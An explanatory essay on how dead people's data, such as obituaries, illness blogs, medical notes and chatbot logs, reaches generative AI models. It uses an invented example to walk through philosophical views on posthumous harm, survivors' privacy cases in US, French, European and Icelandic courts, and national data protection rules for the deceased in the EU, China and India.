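# Protecting the data of dead people in the training and output of generative AI

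## What is a dead person's data, and how does it get into a generative model?

People who die leave behind records such as messages, photographs, medical notes, social media accounts and, more recently, conversations with chatbots. Other people add to these by writing obituaries, condolences and accounts of the death. Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images or sound after training on vast numbers of examples. Their developers take much of this training material from the web, where a good deal of the writing is about people who have died. Some companies also sell griefbots (or deadbots), AI systems that imitate a particular dead person for the people who knew them. Startups build these from emails, photos and voice recordings, according to a July 2026 CBS News report, *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Protecting the dead and their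 survivors therefore involves both what goes into a model during training and what comes out of it afterwards.

Post-mortem data means information that identifies a person who has died, whoever created or holds it. *Our Data After Us*, an October 2025 report by the French data protection authority (CNIL), uses the phrase in nearly the same sense and includes indirect identification. A hospital note with the name removed still identifies someone if only one person matches the date of death, village and rare disease it records. The dead person need not have written the data or even known about it. For example, France's statistics bureau publishes a monthly file of deaths as open data, and a public search engine built on such files covers 27 million deaths since 1970.

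End-of-life data is post-mortem data about a person's last illness, dying or manner of death, such as a hospice chart, a coroner's finding or a blog post about stopping chemotherapy. Bereavement data is what survivors write or record about a death and their grief, and much of it is about living people. The two often appear on the same page. On the French site LibraMemoria, which CNIL describes, each press obituary links to a page where visitors can leave a condolence message or light a virtual candle. These messages appear below the notice about the dead person and contain the words, and often the names, of living people.

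Advice forums hold a lot of bereavement data too. Khadka, Goswami and Das (2026), in *Who Acts When the User Is Gone?*, collected 800 public Reddit posts about the phones, accounts and files of people who had died. The dead person's children were the largest group trying to deal with these, at 28.6%. The researchers left out usernames and paraphrased the posts they used so that readers couldn't find the writers by searching for their wording. A crawler collecting training data from the same forum copies the exact wording unless its operator adds a step to change it.

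### How much of it there is

A much-repeated forecast has dead users outnumbering the living on Facebook by about 2070. It is an old forecast, and it depends on an assumption that its makers did not believe. Öhman and Watson (2019), in *Are the dead taking over Facebook?*, combined Facebook's 2018 user numbers, by country and age, with United Nations mortality projections up to 2100. In their low scenario nobody joins after 2018 and nobody leaves except by dying, so the number of users of age *a* in year *t* follows from the year before:

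users(*a*, *t*) = users(*a* − 1, *t* − 1) × (1 − death rate(*a* − 1, *t* − 1))

In the no-growth scenario, Facebook would have 500 million dead profiles by 2060 and 1.4 billion by 2100. The dead would overtake the living in about 50 years, which the University of Oxford's press release, *Digital graveyards*, gives as 2070. In the high scenario, Facebook grows by 13% a year in every country until everybody has an account. It would then have 4.9 billion dead profiles by 2100, but the dead would stay in the minority all century because new users keep joining. Öhman and Watson called the no-growth scenario "highly unlikely" and both scenarios implausible, and expected the truth to fall between them.

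Later versions of the figure do not improve on it. In Uppsala University's *Researcher wants to see shared power over data of deceased* (2024), Öhman puts the crossover three to four decades away, sooner than the paper did, but he cites the same 2019 calculation. ExpressVPN, a company that sells private internet connections, made a newer projection using 2024 data for eight countries. It projects 659 million dead American users by 2100 across Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok combined, counting a person with an account on all four platforms four times. For Facebook alone, it projects about 279 million dead Americans, more than double what Öhman and Watson found in either scenario. The company assumes that each platform's user base stays constant, yet it attributes the American total to "a continuously growing user base". It gives no new date for a Facebook crossover.

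The low scenario is still useful as a lower bound. It seems safe to expect hundreds of millions of dead people's profiles by 2060 unless Facebook closes or starts deleting them, and the count leaves out everyone who died before 2018. Nearly a third of French people have already come across content from a dead person's social media account, according to a November 2024 survey summarised in CNIL's *10th IP Report* (2025).

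Profiles are only a rough guide to training data, though. The platform can reach the private parts of an account, which web crawlers cannot. Öhman and Watson pointed out in 2019 that a company might train new models on its dead users' data, and that it would face few legal obstacles.

### Anna's records

Anna, an invented example, dies of cancer in a hospice. Her obituary appears on twelve websites because memorial and genealogy sites copied it from the local newspaper. She leaves a public blog about her illness, a long thread of messages with her sister, hospital notes, and a year of conversations with a chatbot, which she asked about symptoms, pain relief and how to give her family bad news. Her cancer had an inherited cause, and she named the gene on her blog. Her sister announced the death in the blog's last post, and readers left condolences under it.

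Almost all of this data about Anna is also about other people. Anyone who knows the family can learn from the blog that her sister may carry the same gene. European data protection authorities gave a similar example in a 2007 opinion that CNIL cites. A record that a dead mother had haemophilia can reveal that her living son has it, because the gene is on the X chromosome, which a son gets from his mother. Öhman argued more generally on the podcast Chasing Leviathan that anyone who cares about the privacy of those close to them should care what happens to their own data after death.

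The message thread is harder still to divide because the sister wrote half of it. If Anna's half were deleted, a reader could still guess most of what she had said from the sister's replies, and publishing only Anna's half would expose the sister in the same way. Survivors also don't always want the same thing. In some of the Reddit posts, Khadka and colleagues found that a child wanted to close an account while a partner wanted to keep the messages in it.

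### Privacy, dignity and publicity

The usual term for the interest at stake is post-mortem privacy. *The Politics of Postmortem Privacy* (Figueroa, 2026) traces the term to a 2013 article by the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Edina Harbinja, who used it to mean a person's right to preserve and control what becomes of their information, dignity, integrity, secrets or memory after death. Because this definition covers several interests, it helps to keep "privacy" for the question of who may know something, and to treat dignity and publicity separately.

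Dignity concerns how others treat and portray the dead person, and someone can violate it without revealing a secret. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) makes this distinction for griefbots, arguing that a system that generates new answers will attribute to the dead person things he or she never said, some of which may be false, offensive or out of character. If the dead can be wronged at all, a griefbot of Anna that recommended the treatment she regretted would violate her dignity, even if every fact about her illness were already public.

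Publicity concerns who may profit from a person's name, face or voice. If a hospice chain used Anna's cloned voice in an advertisement, her family might object that nobody had asked or paid them, even if the script was flattering and contained nothing private. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which controls this kind of commercial use. Figueroa notes that scholars list this right, along with medical confidentiality, among the areas where American law already protects something like the privacy of the dead, whereas European approaches more often start from dignity.

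One act can affect all of these interests, to very different degrees. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) cites the case of Jennifer Crecente, a murdered young woman whom somebody later turned into a chatbot on Character.AI, where users create and talk to characters. Her name and her murder were publicly known. The wrong was mostly that a stranger controlled an imitation of her, and partly that a company ran it as part of its business. The distinction also matters for remedies. A licence fee settles a publicity complaint but not a privacy one, and sealing a medical file doesn't stop anyone from building an imitation out of public blog posts.

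### Four routes into a system

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to calculate which piece of text is likely to come next. During training, software gives the model a stretch of real text, compares its prediction of the next piece with what the author wrote, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Many image generators are trained in a similar way. The software adds random noise to a picture and adjusts the weights until the model gets better at removing it. In both cases the result is a file of numbers, which does not store Anna's obituary as a separate document.

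Pretraining is the long first stage of this process. Developers collect huge amounts of text and images, mostly by copying public web pages, then filter the collection, remove some of the duplicates and train the model on what is left. Any single page is a tiny share of the data, and it can be included without anyone choosing it or noticing that the person it describes is dead.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of documents chosen for a purpose, such as medical questions and answers, users' past chats or one person's letters. The weights change in the same way as in the original training, but each document affects them far more because there are fewer documents and the software may go through the set several times.

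Retrieval gives a model text without changing its weights. The operator keeps documents in a searchable collection. When a user asks something, the system finds the best-matching passages and adds them to the model's input, which the model uses to write its answer. A chatbot that searches the live web works the same way, with the web as its collection.

The prompt is the text or images a user enters directly. It does not change the weights either, and the model can use it only while it remains part of the input. However, the company running the chatbot usually stores the conversation, and if it later fine-tunes a model on stored conversations, text from the prompt becomes training data.

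The difference between weights and stores matters to anyone who wants something removed. An operator can delete a document from a retrieval collection or a chat log, and the system can then no longer access that copy. Deleting a web page after a model has trained on it does not change the model. Deleting the page from the developer's stored training set only helps with models trained afterwards. In their proposed rule for chatbot companies, van Kempen and colleagues ask separately for deletion of a dead user's data and for "removal of model influence".

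Memorisation is when a model retains particular training examples in a form that someone can recover from the model. Regurgitation is when its output repeats memorised text or images exactly or almost exactly. A griefbot that quotes one of Anna's messages from a retrieval collection is copying from a file, which is neither memorisation nor regurgitation, and deleting the file stops the copying.

### Where each of Anna's records could go

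| Record | Likeliest route | Other possible routes |
|---|---|---|
| Obituary on twelve websites | Pretraining | Retrieval, through web search |
| Illness blog | Pretraining | Retrieval, through web search; fine-tuning of a griefbot |
| Messages with her sister | Prompt or retrieval, if the sister uploads them to a griefbot service | Fine-tuning by the same service |
| Hospital notes | Retrieval, in a hospital's own records assistant | Fine-tuning of a medical model; prompt, if a relative or doctor pastes them in |
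| Chatbot conversations | Prompt, as Anna typed them | Fine-tuning, if the company trains on users' chats |

The obituary is the least private item and probably the hardest to withdraw. If it is taken down from eleven sites, a crawler can still collect it from a twelfth. Developers' filters catch identical copies fairly easily, but they may miss copies of the same notice that appear with different headings, adverts and condolences on each site. A model that trains on a text repeatedly is more likely to memorise it.

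There may be copies of the blog that Anna never knew about. Web archives keep snapshots of personal sites, and in 2023 the French national library took in more than 12 million blogs from Skyblog before the platform shut down. According to CNIL, the bloggers were told beforehand of their right to object, but any who had already died could not have used it.

A living person normally has to act before a model has access to the messages or the hospital notes. That person may mean well. CNIL mentions relatives who want the medical file because they doubt the stated cause of death, and such a relative could easily paste forty pages of notes into a chatbot and ask what went wrong. The notes, including the names of Anna's nurses, would then be in a company's logs under the relative's account.

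Anna's own chats were in such logs from the start. When van Kempen and colleagues read the companies' policies in 2025, OpenAI could use what people typed to improve its models unless they opted out. It typically removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. Replika, which sells AI companions, also trained on its users' messages. If Anna's chatbot had similar terms and she never opted out, some of her chats from the last year of her life may have been used for fine-tuning while she was still alive. If her sister can get into the account, she can delete the history, but that will not change a model already trained on it.

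## Is it the dead or the living who are wronged?

If a language model repeats what Anna's blog disclosed about her inherited gene, her sister has an obvious complaint. Philosophers have long disputed whether Anna, who is dead, has one too, and the answer has practical consequences. A right that belongs to the dead could in principle last for centuries, and a court would have to decide who may speak for them. Survivors' rights end when the survivors die and cover only what hurts them.

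In this test case, no survivor is hurt. Suppose Anna password-protected one post on her blog, in which she admitted that she had never finished the degree she claimed to have. Her employer has since closed, her parents are dead, and her sister would not mind if she found out. After Anna's death the protection fails, a crawler copies the post, and a model trained on it repeats the admission to a stranger.

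### Can anything harm Anna now?

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that nothing can harm the dead. In his *Letter to Menoeceus* he argued that everything good or bad for us lies in experience, and that death ends experience. While we exist, death has not arrived, and once it arrives we no longer exist. He wanted to cure people of the fear of death, but his argument also applies to a leak of a dead person's data. The person can't learn of the leak or feel ashamed, and no longer exists to be harmed by it.

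Epicurus made two assumptions, that harm requires an experience and that it requires a living subject. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg attacked the first in *Harm to Others* (1984). If people in a distant town despise a man because of a slander, he is worse off even if he never finds out. Feinberg defined harm as a setback to an interest, meaning a stake in how things turn out. Much of what people want is for the world to be a certain way, such as for their children to do well, and that can fail to happen whether or not they are alive to be disappointed.

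That still leaves the question of who is harmed. Feinberg took his answer from George Pitcher's *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984). Pitcher agreed that nobody can harm a corpse, but argued that the person harmed is the one who was alive, whom he called the ante-mortem person. This looks like backward causation, since the leak happens after that person's life has ended. Pitcher replied with an example. If the world blew up during the term of the president after Ronald Reagan, it would be true even during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. The explosion would make that true without changing anything that happened while Reagan was in office. In the same way, the leak makes it true that Anna, as she typed, had an interest that was going to fail.

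On this view the leak harms Anna, provided she had a real stake in keeping the secret. If she set the password on a whim and forgot about it, the leak does her little harm. The view also oddly implies that Anna was already worse off while she was alive and content, though nobody could have known. The legal scholars Allen and Rothman (2024), in *Postmortem Privacy*, note that critics still raise the problem of backward causation. Pitcher's example seems to answer that objection, but it gives less support to the claim that a fact which never touched Anna's life made her life go worse. Anyone who shares Epicurus's intuition will probably reject that claim.

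### Wills and informational bodies

The legal scholar Edina Harbinja bases her case on autonomy instead. In *Post-mortem Privacy 2.0* (2017), she argues that since the law already lets people decide what happens to their property after death, it should let them do the same with their personal information. J. C. Buitelaar reaches a similar conclusion in *Post-mortem Privacy and Informational Self-determination* (2017). He extends to the dead an idea from German constitutional law, that people should decide for themselves who may use information about them.

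Anna's password is then a kind of instruction, and overriding it wrongs her whether or not it harms her interests. This fits the test case well, but the comparison with wills is weaker than it looks, because a will has living beneficiaries with a reason to enforce it and nobody inherits anything if the post stays locked.

Allen and Rothman use the same comparison more cautiously. They think the law has more reason to follow a dead person's wishes about privacy than about property, since following privacy wishes doesn't leave land or buildings to waste. But they hesitate to describe this as respecting the autonomy of the dead. The dead can't be consulted, and wishes formed before a technology existed may be a poor guide to its use. Anna's password plainly shut out readers, but we can't know whether she would have minded a model training on the post without ever repeating it.

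In *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information* (2017), Carl Öhman and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argue that personal information is part of what makes someone who they are, so what remains online after they die is an "informational body". In a 2018 paper, they drew on the ethics code that museums follow for human remains, which allows a collection to hold and study a body but requires that it be treated with dignity. In their view, companies should not use digital remains merely to make money.

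If a dead person's data is treated like a corpse, Anna's secret is protected even if she had stopped caring about it, but so are her soup recipes. The analogy therefore explains why a business shouldn't exploit her whole blog better than it explains what is special about the one post she locked. It also fits shared data poorly, because a corpse is a single object that belongs to one person, whereas Anna's sister wrote half of their message thread.

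### What living people hold back

Allen and Rothman find the interests of the dead a weak basis for legal rights. They argue mostly from the interests of the living, including everyone who expects to die, whom they call "future-decedents". A patient who thinks her medical file will become public after her death may tell her doctor less and get worse treatment as a result. Someone who expects software to imitate her voice may make fewer recordings of it. These harms fall on living people who can experience them, so the argument is compatible with Epicurus's view that the dead cannot be harmed.

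The US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998). Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer, had consulted an attorney nine days before he killed himself, and prosecutors later wanted the attorney's notes. The Court refused, six to three. The majority reasoned that clients speak more frankly if they know their words will stay confidential after death, because they may worry about their reputation or about harm to friends and family.

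The Court was mostly reasoning about how clients are likely to behave, and there is little firm evidence. Allen and Rothman doubt a related claim, that performers work harder if their heirs can sell their image, because hardly anyone has documented such an effect. But they don't ask for similar proof that fear of exposure silences people. That effect is more believable for a patient deciding what to tell a doctor, or for Anna asking a chatbot about pain relief, than for someone writing a typical post.

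On this argument, the leak in the test case does not wrong Anna. It matters only if other people hear about it and start leaving things out of their own diaries. The argument therefore supports a general rule that people can rely on while they are alive, but it gives nobody grounds to complain about a single leak that went unnoticed.

### Historians and quarrelling heirs

Any such rule has drawbacks. A historian studying people who lied about their qualifications might find Anna's locked post useful because she was candid in it. Allen and Rothman recount that in 1893 a federal court in Massachusetts thought it would be a remarkable exception to press freedom if publishers needed a family's approval to publish a biography of a dead inventor. Survivors can also use privacy to hide a relative's crimes or bigotry. The musical about Michael Jackson that his estate endorsed leaves out the singer's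 disputed relationships with young boys.

Relatives may not know what the dead person wanted. Women who had known the philanthropist Mary Hamilton Schuyler planned to honour her with a statue at the 1893 World's Fair, beside one of the suffrage campaigner Susan B. Anthony. Her stepson sued, saying she was a private woman who would have hated it. Under cross-examination he seemed to know little about her work, and her friends testified that she would have been pleased. He lost in New York's highest court in 1895.

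Families also disagree among themselves. In 2018 the estate of Martin Luther King Jr., then controlled mainly by his sons, licensed one of his sermons for a truck advertisement. The King Center, which his daughter Bernice ran, objected.

Allen and Rothman would settle such conflicts differently depending on the subject. They would defer to survivors on grieving and on facts that expose the survivors. On commercial use, and on whether to keep or erase data, they would follow the dead person's earlier choices, and heirs without written instructions might have to prove those choices by clear and convincing evidence. They would protect speech about the dead more strongly than speech about the living. How long a right lasts would depend on its purpose. Claims based on grief might last one year as a starting point, since grief usually eases by then, while protection for facts about a living relative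 could last for that relative's lifetime.

This is a proposal for reform. American courts have mostly been willing to help survivors over pictures of a death.

### Photographs of the dead in American courts

The leading case on survivors' privacy also arose from Foster's death. Police photographed his body in a park outside Washington, and five investigations concluded that he had killed himself. Allan Favish, a lawyer who didn't believe them, asked for the photographs under the Freedom of Information Act. The government refused, citing an exemption for law enforcement records whose release could be an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy. Favish argued that privacy means control over information about oneself, so only Foster could have had a privacy interest in the photographs.

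In *National Archives and Records Administration v. Favish* (2004), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that Vincent Foster's relatives had a privacy interest of their own in images of his death scene. His sister had sworn that a photograph already leaked to the press gave her nightmares and insomnia. The justices stressed that the family was not acting for Foster or his reputation, and that "a different set of considerations would control" if it were. They quoted the 1895 ruling about the Schuyler statue, in which New York judges said that any right to protect a dead relative's memory belongs to the living.

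A requester could outweigh the family's interest by showing a significant public interest that the pictures were likely to serve. Somebody alleging official misconduct needed evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe it might have happened, and Favish had none. *Dead weight balance*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, called the decision painful for reporters, who regularly have to pursue leads that may come to nothing. The objection is fair because the photographs may be the only evidence of a botched investigation.

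*Favish* concerns a statute on government records, so it gives families no claim against a private publisher. The Ninth Circuit's *Marsh v. County of San Diego* (2012) went further, but only against the state. Brenda Marsh's two-year-old son Phillip died of a head injury in 1983, and a jury convicted her then boyfriend of murder. A court set the conviction aside almost two decades later. The prosecutor, Jay Coulter, who had since retired, had kept a copy of an autopsy photograph of Phillip as a memento and sent it to a newspaper and a television station.

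The judges held that the US Constitution protects a parent's control over a dead child's remains, memory and images against unwarranted public exploitation by the government. They believed they were the first court to say so. Marsh still lost the case. Coulter contacted the press six years after he retired, so he had acted as a private citizen. He had made copies while still a prosecutor, but he had immunity for that because the right was not clearly established then.

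Fourteen years later the right is still insecure outside the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. In the Third Circuit's *Brookins v. City of Philadelphia* (2026), a police officer used his own phone to photograph a man who had jumped from an overpass, and sent the picture to colleagues as a joke. Someone posted it online, and at least two people forwarded it to the man's mother. Two of the three judges found that rulings from one appeals court and two trial courts were too few to make the right clearly established, and did not decide whether it exists. The third, Judge Roth, would have recognised it. All three rejected the mother's separate claim for emotional distress because her lawyers had not cited evidence that the photograph, rather than her son's death, had caused her distress.

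Written accounts get much less protection than pictures. Allen and Rothman describe a 2010 California case in which police officers circulated photographs of a young woman decapitated in a car crash. The court let her parents sue over the photographs but said that families have no right of privacy in a description of a death. An earlier federal court rejected a mother's claim over a lurid magazine story about her daughter's murder. Sound recordings can also get more protection than text. In *Favish* the justices cited with approval a ruling that let NASA withhold a tape of the *Challenger* astronauts' last words, because hearing the voices would hurt the astronauts' families.

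### A president's doctor and a murdered prefect

French courts have been more willing to restrain private publishers, and the European Court of Human Rights has had to decide how far they may go. François Mitterrand, the French president, learned in 1981 that he had cancer and hid it from the public for about a decade. He died on 8 January 1996. Nine days later the publisher Plon released *Le Grand Secret*, in which his former physician, Claude Gubler, described the illness and the efforts to conceal it. Mitterrand's widow and children sued at once, and a Paris judge halted distribution the next day. By then Plon had sold about 40,000 copies.

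The national judgments that the European Court of Human Rights set out in *Éditions Plon v. France* (2004) mix the interests of the dead and the living. Mitterrand's family complained of an invasion of his privacy and of injury to their own feelings. The Paris appeal court said that a patient's death doesn't release a doctor from confidentiality, and a criminal court gave Gubler a suspended four-month sentence. In October 1996 a civil court awarded the widow 100,000 francs and the other claimants 80,000 each, and kept the ban in place with no end date. Its judges applied the self-censorship argument to a dead patient, reasoning that medical secrecy protects more than the person who confided, because everyone who needs a doctor has to be able to trust one.

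The European Court of Human Rights accepted the temporary ban but rejected the permanent one as a breach of freedom of expression. The family was newly bereaved, so a judge had good reason to stop sales while the courts considered the case. By October the family had won damages and the secret was widely known, so adding an indefinite ban was disproportionate. The Court also thought the public interest in discussing Mitterrand's presidency grew over time. Gubler's duty of silence did not lapse, but the case for suppressing the book weakened within nine months.

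Timing also mattered in the European Court of Human Rights case *Hachette Filipacchi Associés v. France* (2007). A gunman killed Claude Érignac, the prefect of Corsica, in February 1998. Within two weeks, the magazine *Paris-Match* printed a photograph of his body lying in the road. *Case of Hachette Filipacchi Associés (Paris-Match) v. France* (Voorhoof, 2007) reports that his widow and children sought injunctions against several companies. In the end, the French courts ordered the magazine only to print a statement that the family had not consented to the picture and regarded it as an intrusion into their grief.

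The European judges found no violation of free expression, given how recent the death was and how little the order required. Judge Vajić dissented, pointing out that television had already shown the photograph at home and abroad, and that the killer had chosen Érignac because he was a public figure.

### A daughter's objection in Iceland

*Guðmundsdóttir v. Iceland*, which Iceland's Supreme Court decided in 2003, is the closest of these cases to AI training because it involved data in bulk. A 1998 law allowed a company to build a single national database from the population's medical records. Living people could opt out, but when Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked the authorities to keep out the records of her father, who had died in 1991, they refused.

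The judges held that she could not opt out on his behalf but could object on her own, because someone might infer her hereditary traits from his file. They also doubted the promised anonymity. Encrypting names and identity numbers was not enough if age, home town, occupation and diagnosis together could still identify one person. The law also left too much of the protection to later decisions by officials.

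Unlike the Fosters, Guðmundsdóttir did not need a gruesome image or proof of distress, and she succeeded before anyone had published anything. But her argument covers only what a record reveals about a relative, such as an inherited illness, so it would help Anna's sister with information about the gene but not about the degree.

### What Anna's sister would have to prove

All these disputes except the Icelandic case began when someone chose to publish or request a particular picture or book. Applying them to a model takes some guesswork, but they suggest what a survivor's claim would need. Suppose a model prints part of Anna's hospice notes, or generates an image very close to a photograph of her dying.

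Her sister would first need a relationship that the court recognises. Foster's sister qualified under the information statute, but the constitutional right in *Marsh* grew partly out of a parent's authority over a child. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions, *Particular Rights Fourteenth Amendment Due Process Interference with Parent Child Relationship*, state that siblings cannot sue under the Fourteenth Amendment for the loss of a sibling. That right also binds only the government. She would need an ordinary privacy or emotional distress claim to sue an AI company, and the law on such claims varies from state to state.

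She would then have to show that the details in the output are real. If the model invented the details of Anna's death, it disclosed no private fact, and Allen and Rothman found that the American claim for false portrayal almost never extends to the dead. Some countries separately punish insults to a dead person's memory. If the details are accurate, an American court would still ask whether they reached the public and whether the public had a legitimate interest in them. The first test usually requires disclosure to many people. One answer in a private chat might not qualify, so she would want to show that anyone could get the same text by asking the model.

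The image would give her a much better chance than the notes. She would also need evidence, perhaps from a doctor, that seeing it harmed her beyond the grief she already had, since the mother's distress claim in *Brookins* failed for lack of such evidence. A claim for intentional infliction of distress would also raise the question of whether the company knew what its model might produce, whereas a police officer who forwards a photograph as a joke knows what they are sending.

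In France she could sue a private company directly, as the Mitterrands and the Érignacs did. Those cases suggest she would have the best chance if she sued soon after the death and asked for a limited remedy. An order to block one output resembles the order to publish a statement in *Paris-Match*. An order to withdraw the whole model would be closer to the permanent ban on Gubler's book, and would also remove a great deal that has nothing to do with Anna.

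### People with nobody to object

A survivor's claim doesn't protect dead people who have no survivors. The justices in *Favish* worried that murderers would request autopsy photographs of their victims, and they relied on the families' privacy to prevent it, which wouldn't help a victim with no family. Nor would it help people whose relatives don't care, can't afford a lawyer, or are leaking the material themselves. Close friends and unmarried partners may grieve more than the next of kin and still have no standing. The claim also weakens as survivors die, although the records remain.

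Allen and Rothman suggest that courts could appoint a steward to act for a dead person, as they do for people who lack mental capacity. They credit the legal scholar Fred Smith Jr. with arguing that fairness may require something like this for victims of slavery or genocide who have no traceable relatives. They also suggest that legislators could set default rules that apply without anyone coming forward, such as a fixed period after death during which nobody may release the person's health information or digitally reanimate them. Such rules would cover Anna's hospital notes even if she had no sister, but not the post about her degree.

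## Does data protection law cover the dead?

A few European countries already have default rules of the kind Allen and Rothman suggest, but the European Union as a whole does not. Its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for collecting or using personal data, and it lets people ask for a copy of their data, demand its correction or erasure, and object to some uses. Recital 27, a paragraph in the preamble, excludes the dead and lets each member state make its own rules about their data.

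The GDPR excludes the dead only in its preamble, which doesn't bind courts as the numbered articles do. The articles refer to "natural persons" without adding that they must be alive. Still, regulators treat the exclusion as settled. Recitals 158 and 160 repeat it for archives and historical research, where covering the dead would probably cause the most trouble. In 2022 the EU adopted a declaration that everyone should be able to decide what happens to their accounts and information after death, but CNIL notes that it is not binding.

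While Anna is alive, the GDPR gives her posts about chemotherapy its strictest protection because they concern her health. In Germany or the Netherlands, that protection ends on the day she dies, except where a post also concerns a living person.

### What the member states have added

| Country | What the law adds for dead people's data | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | The whole GDPR, for 10 years | The provision names nobody |
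| Estonia | A consent rule, for 10 years, or 20 if the person died as a minor | Heirs |
| France | Instructions left in life; failing those, some rights for heirs, including objection | The person named in the instructions, or the heirs |
| Italy | GDPR rights from access to objection | Anyone with an interest of their own, or acting for the dead person or for family reasons |
| Spain | Access, correction and erasure | Relatives, heirs, and people or institutions the dead person chose |
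| Portugal | GDPR protection for sensitive data, private life, images and communications | The person the deceased named, or the heirs |
| Slovenia | Access on request | Spouse, partner, children, parents and heirs |
| Ireland | A duty to keep the data secure | The provision names nobody |
| Germany, Netherlands | Nothing in data protection law | Nobody |

Denmark's rule is the simplest and, on paper, the strongest. But because it doesn't say who may exercise Anna's rights, it is more useful to a regulator investigating a hospital than to a sister who wants a page removed. It also protects all data for the same ten years, which seems long for a forgotten shopping account but short for data about an inherited gene, which may still matter to relatives decades later.

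Estonia's rule is less strict than it sounds. If Anna consented to some use of her data, her consent stays valid for ten years after her death unless she decided otherwise. For any other use during those ten years, a company needs either an heir's consent or another legal basis, and AI developers usually claim to have another basis. No one needs permission to use only basic obituary facts, such as the name, the dates of birth and death, and the place of burial.

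Under French law, Anna's own wishes come first. Article 85 of the Data Protection Act lets people leave instructions about the storage, erasure and disclosure of their data after death. Anna could give instructions to a single company, but accepting its general terms doesn't count as giving them. She could also leave general instructions covering all her data. Parliament meant these to go into a national register, but CNIL reported in October 2025 that the decrees needed to set it up were still missing. It pointed people to notaries instead. If Anna leaves no instructions, her heirs can close her accounts, have her data updated, or object to its continued use.

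France reverses the default for medical research. Article 86 lets researchers use a dead person's health information, including the cause of death on the death certificate, unless the person refused in writing while alive, so patients who never heard of the rule have in effect agreed to it.

Italy gives survivors the widest set of rights. The Italian code covers the rights in Articles 15 to 22 of the GDPR, including erasure and objection, although CNIL's summary mentions only access and protection from automated decisions. For online services, people can prohibit survivors from using these rights by saying so in writing, so a woman could stop her sister from reading her chatbot history. The prohibition can't harm other people's property rights arising from the death or their ability to defend their interests in court. Spain also lets people bar their relatives from accessing their data, except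 data about the estate.

Portugal's rule is probably the best fit for end-of-life data, because its 2019 data protection act covers the kinds of data most likely to matter rather than all data for a fixed number of years. It would protect Anna's hospital notes and messages but not her soup recipes.

### Why the counts differ

CNIL counts eleven member states with specific provisions on the dead. The *GDPR Guide to National Implementation*, by the law firm White & Case, lists 14 member states, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and the United Kingdom. The firm includes obligations that come only from regulators' guidance, whereas CNIL counts states that adopted provisions after the GDPR entered into force.

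This doesn't explain every difference. CNIL describes the United Kingdom as having no specific framework, while White & Case lists it among the places that impose obligations. The firm also leaves France off its list of countries that give rights to heirs, although Article 85 plainly grants them. For deciding what a company owes Anna's family, the national statute is a better guide than either total.

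The White & Case guide also lists thirteen member states that had added no rules on dead people's data, including Austria, Belgium, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Poland.

### The Dutch decide to wait

In January 2023, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked whether national law should extend the GDPR to the dead. The government answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2024), a set of replies to the lower house of parliament. It considered the idea worth studying but not ready for legislation, and thought European countries should address it together.

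The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tried again in *Pak de kans om broodnodige verbeteringen in privacywetgeving door te voeren*, a paper it submitted for a parliamentary round table on 4 December 2024. CNIL accurately describes this as a call for parliament to examine the issue, but the request is only one sentence in an annex of smaller improvements. In it, the authority asks parliament to consider how far the GDPR should cover dead people's data, and proposes no legal text.

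Members of the Dutch upper house raised the subject again in 2025. In the Eerste Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2025), the government replied that there was no consensus on the problem or the direction a law should take. It noted that some member states put relatives in charge while others follow instructions the dead person left, and it left the decision to the next cabinet. The data protection act that followed in June 2026, Staatsblad's *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (2026), amends the Dutch GDPR rules on subjects including accountants and medical files but does not extend them to the dead.

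The table above lends some support to the government's point that there is no obvious model. Waiting for Europe is harder to defend, because Recital 27 leaves the matter to national parliaments. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legal reform, has worked on a common approach since 2023, but its proposals have no legal force.

### Protection through the living

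Even where national law does not mention the dead, their data is sometimes protected indirectly. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of European data protection authorities that met before the GDPR took effect, described three ways this happens in its Opinion 4/2007.

Dead people can benefit from data protection law in practice when a company doesn't know which of its customers have died, because it will find it easier to follow the rules for everybody than to sort the dead from the living. This is especially true of AI developers, since a web crawler has no general way of telling whether the person on a page is still alive. But this practical benefit doesn't give the dead a legal right. Once Anna's family proves that she is dead in order to complain, the developer can reply that the GDPR no longer covers her.

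Data about a dead person can also be data about a living one, as in the working party's example of the mother with haemophilia. That example is unusually clear because the inference about her son is close to certain, whereas Anna's gene shows only a risk for her sister. The sister could still argue that the information relates to her, since an insurer or employer could use it to treat her differently. The EU's Court of Justice has read "personal data" broadly, and held in a 2022 case from Lithuania that the stricter protection for sensitive data also covers information that reveals something sensitive only by inference. But it has not ruled on a relative's genetic risk, and a court might find a mere probability too remote.

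Other laws may also apply, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality, which the French courts enforced after Mitterrand's death. These laws apply to particular roles or types of document. Confidentiality covers Anna's hospital notes because a doctor wrote them, but it doesn't cover the same diagnosis on her blog.

### China, India and California

Article 49 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives consult, copy, correct or delete a dead person's information for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise before dying. This combines the two approaches in the previous section, since the right belongs to the survivors but the dead person's earlier wishes can override it. Like the Icelandic ruling, the law would help Anna's sister with the gene but probably not with the locked post.

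Section 14 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives everyone the right to nominate somebody to exercise their data rights after they die or if they lose capacity. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, the section takes effect in May 2027. It gives no rights to the family of someone who never nominated anyone, and most people who die in the first years after it takes effect will probably not have made a nomination.

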